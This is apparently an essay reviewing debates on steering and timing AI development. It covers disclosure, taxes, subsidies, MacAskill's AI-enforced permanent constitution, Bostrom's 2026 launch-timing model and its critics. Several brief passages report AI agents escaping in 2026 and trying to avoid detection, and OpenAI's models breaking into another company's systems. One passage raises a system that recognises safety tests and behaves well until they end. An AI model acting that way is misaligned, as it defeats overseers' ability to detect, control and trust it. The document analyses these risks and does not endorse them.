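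Their proposal changes who chooses, but it doesn't guarantee a better choice. An artist might want strict limits on training data, while a patient might want researchers to use as much data as possible. But companies now settle such conflicts largely by themselves, and people can't tell whether they would prefer another kind of AI if they don't know how the present kind works. Disclosure would help them judge, however fast AI develops.

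Gebru and colleagues also dismissed the risks from very powerful AI as imaginary. That is much harder to defend after the escapes of 2026. Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the agents in those escapes also tried to avoid detection. But even if Gebru and colleagues were wrong about these risks, they could still be right about disclosure and about who should decide.

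### Subsidies, taxes and rules, or a slowdown?

Most of these authors don't ask anyone to slow AI as a whole. Siddarth and colleagues want researchers and funders to redirect their money, and Gebru and colleagues want regulation. Drago wants investors and engineers to speed up the alternatives. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI that serves individual users, and so has a business interest in that conclusion.

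Tax reform could be a simple first step. Brynjolfsson has pointed out that the United States generally taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose a company can pay a worker $100 plus $25 in tax, or pay $110 for untaxed software that does the same work. It saves $15 by choosing the software, even though the software costs $10 more before tax. Equal taxes would remove that advantage. Software that cost $50 would still be cheaper than the worker, so tax reform would mostly prevent automation that saves money only because of the tax difference.

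Governments can also reserve certain decisions for people. If only a doctor may approve a prescription, companies have a reason to build good tools for doctors. A country can apply such a rule to every service sold within its borders, wherever the software comes from, so it doesn't need a worldwide agreement. It may still lose business to countries without the rule if the product is easy to export.

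Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power before they could compete, and costs fell as manufacturers gained experience. This shows that the cheapest technology of the moment need not win. But choosing between AI tools and agents is different, because a company may care very much whether it still has to employ somebody, while a household doesn't care where its electricity comes from. The subsidies also took decades to work.

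Subsidies might make assistive AI competitive without a slowdown of agents, if they make its use grow fast enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistive system costs three times as much as an agent for the same work, and that each doubling in the use of either cuts its cost by 20 per cent. The assistive system would need about five more doublings than the agent to match its cost. If the use of both doubles every year, the assistive system will always cost three times as much. If subsidies made assistive use double twice a year, the costs would be about equal after five years. If governments instead slowed agents to one doubling every two years, it would take about ten.

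In AI a subsidy may not be enough, because companies already spend so much on the leading method. Moving people to other work might help more. Drago notes that a few researchers are so valuable that Meta reportedly offered one of them more than a billion dollars. Bengio (2026) published an open letter in October urging employees who care about safety to leave the leading companies. If many of them did, the companies might slow down without any law, though they would also lose some of their most cautious staff.

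Bengio wants limits on AI development as well as new funding. In September he called for controls on AI similar to those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He has also asked companies not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation, which would slow the leading laboratories if they agreed. The delay would give Scientist AI time to catch up, but Bengio asks for it because he fears that people will lose control of AI or that a few will use it to seize power.

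## An AI-enforced constitution: how an early choice could become permanent

Bengio fears that a few people will use AI to seize power, but it is unclear how long they could keep it. Past rulers have all died, and most technological lock-in is temporary too. Light-water reactors have been the leading reactor design for half a century, which is very short compared with a future that might last a billion years. If the effects of bad choices about AI are also temporary, rushing can do only limited harm.

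In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill describes how AI could make a constitution last indefinitely. He takes the argument from "AGI and Lock-in", a longer study by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

### How it would work

Suppose that after somebody builds AGI, one country, company or alliance dominates the world, and its leaders want their constitution to last for ever. They could take four steps:

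1. They train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it.
2. They give the AGI the power to do so. It might run the country itself. Or all military and police robots might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI, and stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties.
3. They store copies of the AGI in several places in case some are destroyed.
4. They reload the original AGI from time to time to check the systems that enforce the constitution, because those systems keep learning and their goals might drift.

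MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

The copies could be very durable. Suppose there are five, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and staff replace lost copies at the end of each year. If the losses are independent, all five would disappear in the same year about once in ten billion years. But a war, a software fault or an order from someone with access to every copy could destroy them together.

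The plan doesn't need a world government. One country could carry it out within its own borders, and two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could confirm that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty.

An AI-enforced constitution would need alignment, which is still unsolved, so today's leaders couldn't complete even the first step. But safety researchers are trying to solve it, and if they succeed, they will also remove a major obstacle to a permanent regime. A slowdown that lasted only until AI was reliably obedient would end when this danger was starting.

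### Why regimes have ended until now

Death has ended the rule of even the most secure dictators. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind or training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might eventually have a similar effect by greatly extending rulers' lives.

Regimes also change because children don't inherit their parents' values exactly. After AGI, most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their makers would choose their values. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on AI citizens designed to be loyal.

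This could happen in a democracy too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designs its successors to agree with it may end that progress without intending harm.

Past regimes fell because their leaders made mistakes, or because a famine or a new technology took them by surprise. Advanced AI could help leaders foresee such events. If people eventually discovered everything there was to discover, no further invention would upset the existing order.

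Foreign enemies have brought down many of the rest. A ruler of the whole world would have none. Several powers could also keep their positions indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks defence might be that easy between star systems. Sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Whoever was strongest when the spacecraft were sent could claim nearly everything and keep it.

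Leaders would probably try to use these powers. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Leaders with better motives would also be tempted, because leaving the future open means accepting some risk that fascists will one day take over.

### What counts as lock-in

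Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. When that feature is the values of everyone with power, they call it global value lock-in.

Under this definition, lock-in can occur even if nothing stays the same. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but its victory could still have ruled out most of the futures the other would have produced. Lock-in can also occur while change remains possible, as when a dictator could give up power but never will.

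MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. A fall of that size could come from a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing, or from many smaller but more certain changes. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He presents the estimate as his own view, without a calculation.

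### Survival multiplied by quality

If people can settle this century how good the future will be, they might do more good by improving it than by making survival more likely. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell compare the two in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They multiply the chance of survival by the quality of the future if people survive, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. Starting from MacAskill's guesses of 80 and 10 per cent, this gives:

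| | Chance of survival | Quality if people survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Better odds of survival | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Better quality | 80% | 15% | 0.12 |

Halving the danger adds 0.01, while raising quality by five points adds 0.04, even though the future would still be far from the best possible.

Both starting figures are judgements. MacAskill and Trammell consider a range from 65 per cent survival and 50 per cent quality to 99 per cent survival and 1 per cent quality. With the first pair, raising survival by the same ten points would add 0.05 and raising quality by the same five points would add only 0.03, so survival would be the better target. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which announced the essays, MacAskill says the argument doesn't work for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely.

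The figure for quality is especially uncertain. MacAskill put it below 1 per cent in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, later raised it to nearly 10 per cent, and now says 5 to 10 per cent. The figure also depends on what people imagine the best feasible future to be, which MacAskill and Trammell define as one better than 99.99 per cent of the futures they think possible.

Under their definition, a future counts as survival unless its value is within a thousandth of zero. If AI systems seized power and built a civilisation worth 1 per cent of the best, that would be survival, and preventing it would count as improving quality. Some of what safety researchers already do is therefore work on quality, as the calculation defines it.

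The calculation also leaves out how hard each improvement is. If raising quality by five points took more than four times as much work as raising survival by ten, working on survival would be the better use of effort. MacAskill and Trammell think this is the weakest part of their case.

They also argue that a world in need of rescue is likely to be a bad one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and 19 per cent quality, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and 1 per cent quality. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run. The average quality of the rescued future is then 1.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent across both kinds of world.

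A reader of the announcement replied that competition increases the danger from AI but has also produced much of human progress, so a world with one all-powerful government might be safer but worse. MacAskill thought history was a poor guide to competition after AGI, and said he was torn about whether power should be centralised.

### Would the effects wash out?

Barnett's doubt about lasting effects is common among people who think about the far future. Many of them expect the effects of any choice to fade over time, or "wash out", unless the choice prevents extinction. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models someone who chooses between actions with near and distant effects and whose information gets less reliable the further ahead they look. If reliability falls quickly enough, they should choose based on the near effects.

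In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines the related objection that distant effects may be almost impossible to predict. Tarsney's model assumes that in the far future, the risk of some event cancelling the effect is the same every year. If that risk were 1 in 1,000, an effect would last 1,000 years on average and have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney made the risk constant partly for simplicity and partly to give the objection its best chance of succeeding.

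MacAskill answers that the risk might fall as a regime gets older. A world government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The government's chance of lasting depends heavily on whether each period is safer than the last. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the government has a 35 per cent chance of lasting about 10,000 years and a 6 per cent chance of lasting a billion. If the risk halves with each period, the government has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

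No such government has ever existed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. His analogy shows that past change doesn't rule out future stability, but it gives no reason to expect it. Any such reason has to come from what AI could do about death, succession, error and enemies.

Critics doubt those reasons. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious that society is malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity. Holden Karnofsky argues that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists lock-in as a weak point of that argument and calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

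Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about competition between emulations, objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values. He notes that cities and nations outlive their members but still change their values, and that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age. He also expects any ruler of the Earth to meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

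The plan's fourth step is meant to prevent the drift Hanson describes, and it might succeed. But even unchanged software often stops working because the world around it has changed. A perfectly preserved AGI would still have to apply an old constitution to situations its drafters never imagined. A government that refused to change might also lose to rivals that adapted, unless it had already defeated them. Hanson's objections make permanent lock-in less likely, but lock-in that ended after a billion years would still do great harm.

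### Would people reach good values anyway?

Perhaps people will eventually agree on what is good wherever they start, so early choices don't matter. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a dictator, given superintelligent advice and time to reflect, would probably create a very good future.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons for doubt. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may end once everybody has plenty of both and has to decide what to use them for, just as two people who leave the same spot in different directions are close together at first but end up far apart.

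Attitudes to slavery and to women have improved greatly, which suggests that people learn. But we judge that progress by modern values, so it is no surprise that history seems to have moved towards them. Some victims also can't campaign for themselves. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and future AI systems might be designed not to complain even if they suffer.

Superintelligent advisers would correct many factual mistakes, but future leaders could choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do today. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may seem so strange that people won't want to act on them. If they don't exist, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to agree.

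MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of today's society, and a minority wants to create as much happiness as the universe can hold. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies, each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The possibility of such trades is one reason to put the quality of the future above 1 per cent.

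Anyone who expects people to reach agreement or trade has less reason to care which kind of AI comes first. But they have more reason to fear a permanent constitution, because people can't act on what they learn, or strike a bargain, if the rules can no longer change.

### Can anyone tell which choice is better?

Even if an effect can last for ever, nobody may be able to predict whether it will be good. MacAskill replies that people who want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the long term already make such predictions, because they judge an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one, as Barnett also pointed out. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to compare a US-led world with a China-led one.

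He also thinks extinction is less of a special case than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If all life on Earth ended, he gives about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If those civilisations were as good as ours, extinction might lose only about a quarter of the value that the astronomical waste argument assumes.

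This shows that sceptics should be consistent, but not that anybody can predict well. A consistent sceptic could conclude that both kinds of effort are a gamble. MacAskill's better reply is that people should aim for "viatopia", which doesn't require them to identify the best future. Viatopia is his word for a society that is safe, tolerates many moral views, makes major decisions thoughtfully, and still has many futures open to it. It is easier to see that a permanent dictatorship closes off futures than to say which future is best.

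### Could a technical design last as long?

An AI-enforced constitution preserves a set of goals, so leaders could replace a language model with a quite different kind of program if they could confirm that the new system had the same goals. Whether transformers or state-space models came first would probably make no difference after a few decades. MacAskill cares much more about whether values persist than whether a particular person or regime does.

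A design might still have permanent effects. No constitution covers every case, so the AGI would have to interpret it, and its training would affect its interpretation. If the original AGI decided that a brain emulation wasn't a person, the fourth step would protect that interpretation as firmly as the text. Grace claims that the first systems shape later ones, and here the first system would do so directly, by checking them.

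A treaty could also lock in an AI design. If two countries trusted each other only because their inspectors could understand the internal workings of each other's AI, they would have to ban military and police systems that the inspectors couldn't understand, including any that later proved better.

The design of AI also affects who gains power. A ruler with autonomous agents could manage without soldiers and officials, who sometimes disobey, while assistive tools would still need people to use them. The lasting effect would then be on the distribution of power, which laws on military AI could protect more directly than a choice between kinds of AI. MacAskill's argument therefore supports caution about who controls AI, and what values it has, much more than it supports waiting for a different technology.

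### What MacAskill recommends

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill recommends slowing down, along with preventing autocracy, delaying decisions about who owns resources in space, and giving major new laws and institutions an expiry date. He warns that he hasn't examined these ideas deeply and that some may do harm.

Expiry dates have a long history. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. An AGI that enforced a whole constitution would also enforce any expiry clause in it. But leaders who wanted permanent power would leave such a clause out, so others would have to insist on it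 while they still had enough influence.

The slowdown MacAskill has in mind would come later than the pauses safety campaigners want. He is mainly concerned with an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do most AI research. People would then face many irreversible decisions within a few years, and slowing the explosion would delay all of them. Some of the learning might also need to happen at a human pace. Stefan Torges's essay, published with Forethought in November 2026, has the subtitle "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming."

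MacAskill suggests something close to the opposite of an immediate pause. Before the intelligence explosion, he says, democracies might speed up their own AI development by removing unnecessary regulation, so that autocracies don't come to dominate. A country with a large lead could then slow down when it mattered most without being overtaken.

He thinks slowing the explosion would be hard mainly because a rival might keep going and governments would struggle to police software improvements. But he thinks American and Chinese leaders would both fear an economy that doubled every six months, because it might remove them from power. Each would also probably find out if the other sped up, and could respond.

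A leading country could refuse to pool its companies' chips, since pooling them would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. It could also require that people make important research decisions. Countries could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, which inspectors could check more easily than software.

Hanson fears that any central authority strong enough to slow competition and protect reflection could become the permanent ruler. MacAskill acknowledges the same danger in plans that rely on a single leading country or project. He therefore prefers a country whose power is spread across several companies, a coalition of democracies, or a project that includes the whole world, though he admits that a project that included China looks politically infeasible for now.

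## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of what waiting costs

Any slowdown, whether now or during an intelligence explosion, also postpones medical advances that might save many of the 62 million people who die each year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how long people could wait before those deaths outweigh the extra safety.

The answer shocked some readers who knew Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, which says that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes catastrophe slightly less likely. That argument counts everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 paper counts only people alive today. Bostrom doesn't claim this person-affecting view is right, and he leaves the impersonal view for later work.

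Bostrom compares the decision to build superintelligence to a heart patient's decision about a risky operation. He prefers this to some other writers' comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, whereas nearly everyone alive today will die within some decades unless medicine improves a great deal.

### Now or never

The first model compares only two options, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which Bostrom calculates by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of 73. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy young adults in rich countries have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and people who always kept that chance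 would live for about 1,400 years on average.

Launching superintelligence lengthens people's lives on average if 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of success is more than 40 years, which is true at any risk of failure below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent, or below 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

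At a risk of 96 per cent, the average is 56 years of life, but this combines a 96 per cent chance of immediate death with a 4 per cent chance of living for many centuries. Very few people would take that bet, and Bostrom's later models partly account for this reluctance.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In the second model people choose when to launch. Safety researchers reduce the risk by a fixed fraction each year, so a risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth a year is 45 per cent after one year and 40.5 per cent after two. Meanwhile, people keep dying at a constant rate. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average remaining life is:

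(1 − e^(−*mt*))/*m* + e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*))/*n*

The first part is the time people live while they wait. The second is the 1,400 years they live after a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait and the chance that the launch succeeds. The death rate is *m* before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year) and *n* after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *p* is the risk of launching immediately. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*).

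Appendix A of the paper gives the launch date that makes the average life longest:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, *r* is 0.105, the expression comes to 2.68, and the best wait is 9.4 years. The formula gives these results for other cases:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
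|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

The top right cell of Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, which seems to be a slip for 31.4. The waits are longest when the risk is high and falls slowly. If the risk falls fast, people soon have a safe enough system, and if it hardly falls at all, they gain little by waiting.

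Under the formula, the risk at which people launch depends only on the death rates and the speed of safety research, however high the risk is at the start. People launch at a risk of 69 per cent if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, 19 per cent if it falls by 10 per cent a year, and 3 per cent if it halves every year. In the example, people therefore wait 9.4 years and then launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody.

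The 1,400-year figure, which some readers complained was arbitrary, matters less here than in the first model. If people lived for a billion years after the launch, the 19 per cent level would rise by less than one percentage point.

The death rate is a more serious problem. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. About 0.75 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year now, though the rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The model therefore has about 960 million people dying in the first five years, compared with 310 million at today's rate. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, using realistic death rates would lengthen the best wait from eight months to most of a decade.

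### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom next supposes that people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. The 1,400 years after a launch are then worth about 33 years at full weight, and the 40 years without one are worth about 18. The limit in the now-or-never model falls from 97 to 44 per cent, and the best waits get longer.

Another version makes life after the launch twice as good as life before it, which is a reason to start sooner. The last one adds caution about large gambles. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, so Bostrom counts an extra decade as worth less to somebody who already expects to live for centuries. If the risk falls by a tenth a year, the best waits are:

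| Version of the model | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after the launch | launch now | 6.7 years |
| With discounting, better life and caution | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The results vary much more when safety progress is slow. If a 50 per cent risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the same four versions give "launch now", a 29-year wait, "launch now" and a 4.4-year wait. Bostrom describes the general pattern as robust, which is true if safety progress is fast or moderate, but nobody has measured how fast it is.

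### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may also get faster once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. Bostrom assumes moderate progress before AGI, very rapid progress for some weeks or months afterwards, fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, each year of research before AGI reduces it by a twentieth, and the first six months of research after AGI halve it. A year's delay before AGI would lower the risk to 19 per cent, while a six-month pause afterwards would lower it to 10 per cent. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause after AGI lasts between a few months and a few years. Reaching AGI quickly is often worthwhile because people can then do the most productive months of safety research with a shorter overall wait.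 Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before using it widely.

The length of the pause should depend on what researchers find. In a further model, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels between 1 and 99 per cent, and a system with a 20 per cent risk fails a safety test 20 per cent of the time. The average risk is 50 per cent before testing, but passing one test would lower it to about 20 per cent and passing a second would lower it to 12, even if the system didn't improve. People should therefore launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones. This approach only helps if a dangerous system can't recognise the tests and behave well until they are over.

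The advice fits the lost-opportunity argument badly, because developers will already have chosen a kind of AI by the time they reach the harbour. A pause then would let people examine that system, and perhaps use it to develop alternatives such as brain emulations. But hurrying beforehand would give those alternatives less time to catch up.

Bostrom is also cautious about pauses in practice, which could go wrong in many ways. If governments paused too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause later when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move research into the armed forces, where outsiders would know less about it. A temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up some of its lead voluntarily, since that pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. For these reasons, he doesn't endorse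 any particular policy.

### Whose deaths, and can people avoid them?

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a few years for a safer system, but someone with advanced cancer may die before it launches. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer an earlier date.

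Bostrom also responds to the objection that people who have reached 70 or so have already had a full life. He says this view probably comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age now, which a successful launch would remove. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

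Anything that keeps people alive during the wait reduces the harm of waiting. If doctors could slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would be about as deadly as a wait of under ten years is now. One reader complained that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Others suggested preserving the brains of people who die, in case later technology could revive them. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in either area would be a reason to wait longer.

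Assistive tools, or a system like Scientist AI, might develop new treatments while governments held back autonomous superintelligence. Delay causes only the deaths that the restricted AI would have prevented and the permitted AI would not. A slowdown that allows medical AI could therefore cause far fewer deaths than a halt to all AI development, though nobody knows how much of the medical benefit depends on the most powerful systems.

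### If waiting also made the future better

Bostrom assumes that life after the launch can be better than life now, but that it will be equally good whenever the launch happens. In his calculation, waiting can make the launch safer but can't lead to a better kind of AI. For the lost-opportunity argument, this is the paper's most important omission, and it is easy to correct.

If people expect to live for centuries after a launch, the few years before it hardly affect the total. The value of a launch then depends on three things multiplied together: the share of people still alive, the chance of success, and the quality of life afterwards. Another year of waiting reduces the first by the death rate and may increase the other two. So waiting pays as long as

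(yearly fall in risk ÷ chance of success) + yearly percentage gain in quality > yearly death rate

If the risk is 10 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, it is 9 per cent after one year. The chance of success rises from 90 to 91 per cent, a relative gain of 1.1 per cent. At the annual death rate of 2.5 per cent that Bostrom uses, the gain in safety doesn't justify waiting unless the quality of life after the launch also improves by about 1.4 per cent for each year of delay. At today's death rate of 0.75 per cent, the gain in safety is enough by itself.

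Grace asked whether caution would be worthwhile with no risk of catastrophe. Quality then has to justify the whole wait. The table gives the improvement that would be needed for five years, and for two of the possible waits for brain emulation:

| Length of wait | At Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | At today's death rate (0.75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 4% |
| 17 years | 53% | 14% |
| 37 years | 152% | 32% |

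These figures support Grace's position surprisingly well. In the hypothetical choice between paths A and B, B was 60 per cent better but took five years. On these figures, even people who cared only about those now alive should wait for B, provided that choosing A would rule it out.

But the improvement has to last. Suppose a better kind of AI would make life twice as good, but people who started with the worse kind would switch to it after 50 years. Over lives of 1,400 years, they would lose less than 2 per cent of the total value by starting with the worse kind. A five-year wait would lose about 4 per cent through deaths, so they would do better to start at once. The gain must also reach people alive today and be likely. If the wait has only a one-in-ten chance of producing something better, the possible improvement would have to be about 40 per cent to justify waiting five years, even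 at today's death rate.

On an impersonal view, individual deaths matter much less because later generations can still benefit. The gains from waiting are instead weighed against the chance that some other disaster ends civilisation in the meantime, so much smaller gains can justify the wait. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, and a 10 per cent risk from AI falls by a tenth a year, the gain in safety alone is eleven times what is needed to justify waiting.

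Even on this view, some risk is worth taking. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching against the background danger of waiting, and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder therefore warned that spreading better safety techniques might not reduce the danger, because these developers could respond by launching earlier.

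The background risk may not be fixed either. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up all technology can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the short run, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage and a richer society is willing to sacrifice more for safety. This is a good reason not to slow all technology, but it applies less clearly to AI alone, where rapid progress may create danger directly.

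### Häggström and other critics

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone objects to a reckless conclusion, Bostrom can say that it follows from one moral view and isn't a recommendation, but people with power may still treat it as a recommendation. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the other half of the analysis may never appear.

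Bostrom replied to similar complaints by saying that ethics may be complicated enough to study one part at a time, and that earlier papers had examined the impersonal view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the surgery comparison is much more memorable than the restriction to existing people. Although the paper's conclusion states both, anyone who quotes only the comparison leaves out the restriction, which is a moral view many readers reject.

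Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and few would accept a substantial risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. One reader considered what would happen if people were willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait would lengthen from eight months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 6 per cent.

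Another critic asked readers to imagine killing 97 per cent of people so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, but it is equivalent in the first model to a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. It is actually better than that risk, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology to develop. Both points are fair, but the second means that the decision can't rest on life expectancy alone.

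The models also leave out some of the worst outcomes. In Bostrom's calculation, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long and healthy life. One reader thought that if developers came close to solving alignment, a small group might use obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. An AI-enforced constitution could have this result. Life under it might be worse than death, in which case living for 1,400 years would increase the harm.

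The objection about consent is harder to answer. Whoever launches superintelligence decides for the whole world, unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have an operation. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. A vote wouldn't satisfy everyone, because delay also imposes deaths on people who haven't agreed to it, but it would be fairer than leaving the choice to a few companies.

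### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

Bostrom's waiting rule treats progress as something that simply happens over time. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish two ways people learn whether a technology is good. They learn by doing when they use more of it, and by waiting as its effects become visible over time. Learning by doing may commit them to something harmful, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

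Suppose a new system is equally likely to be good or bad. Using it everywhere is worth 100 to the public if it is good and −120 if it is bad, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The average is −10, so the public should refuse. A company that suffers only half of the harm expects a gain of 20 and goes ahead. Now suppose a year's use at a tenth of full scale would reveal which kind of system it is. If it is good, the public gets 94, having lost 6 to the delay. If it is bad, the public loses only 12, so the average rises to 41. If people could learn just as much in a year without using the system at all, the average would be 47.

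In this kind of problem, the company may know more than the regulator and may be keener to take risks, and the regulator doesn't know by how much. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result with an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company can expand the technology in each period, which the regulator changes as new information arrives. If the company chooses to go slower than the limit, it usually has a reason that the public would share, so the regulator doesn't need to push it. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the speed limit is also the only such policy that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon.

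Such a limit would have suited the rush to order light-water reactors before anyone knew what they would cost.

For AI, the proof depends on strong assumptions: the regulator can see how far the technology has spread and can enforce the cap, there is one company with no foreign rival, and there is only one technology. In this model, people learn whether that technology is good or bad, but not whether another would have been better. To protect alternatives, a regulator would have to limit the leading kind of AI and leave trials of the others free, which the proof doesn't cover.

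Koh and Sanguanmoo think the pause proposed in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because larger models had done no significant harm and people had learned a lot from them. They wrote this in early June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. That incident shows why the limit has to change with the evidence, though it doesn't show that the 2023 pause was right.

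### When a month's pause helps most

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates how much a month's pause is worth at different times. The scenario covers the 18 months of development after AI automates programming, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. A month of safety research reduces all later danger by 8.3 per cent. A month's pause therefore reduces the danger still ahead by that percentage, but adds the danger of having the current system in use for another month.

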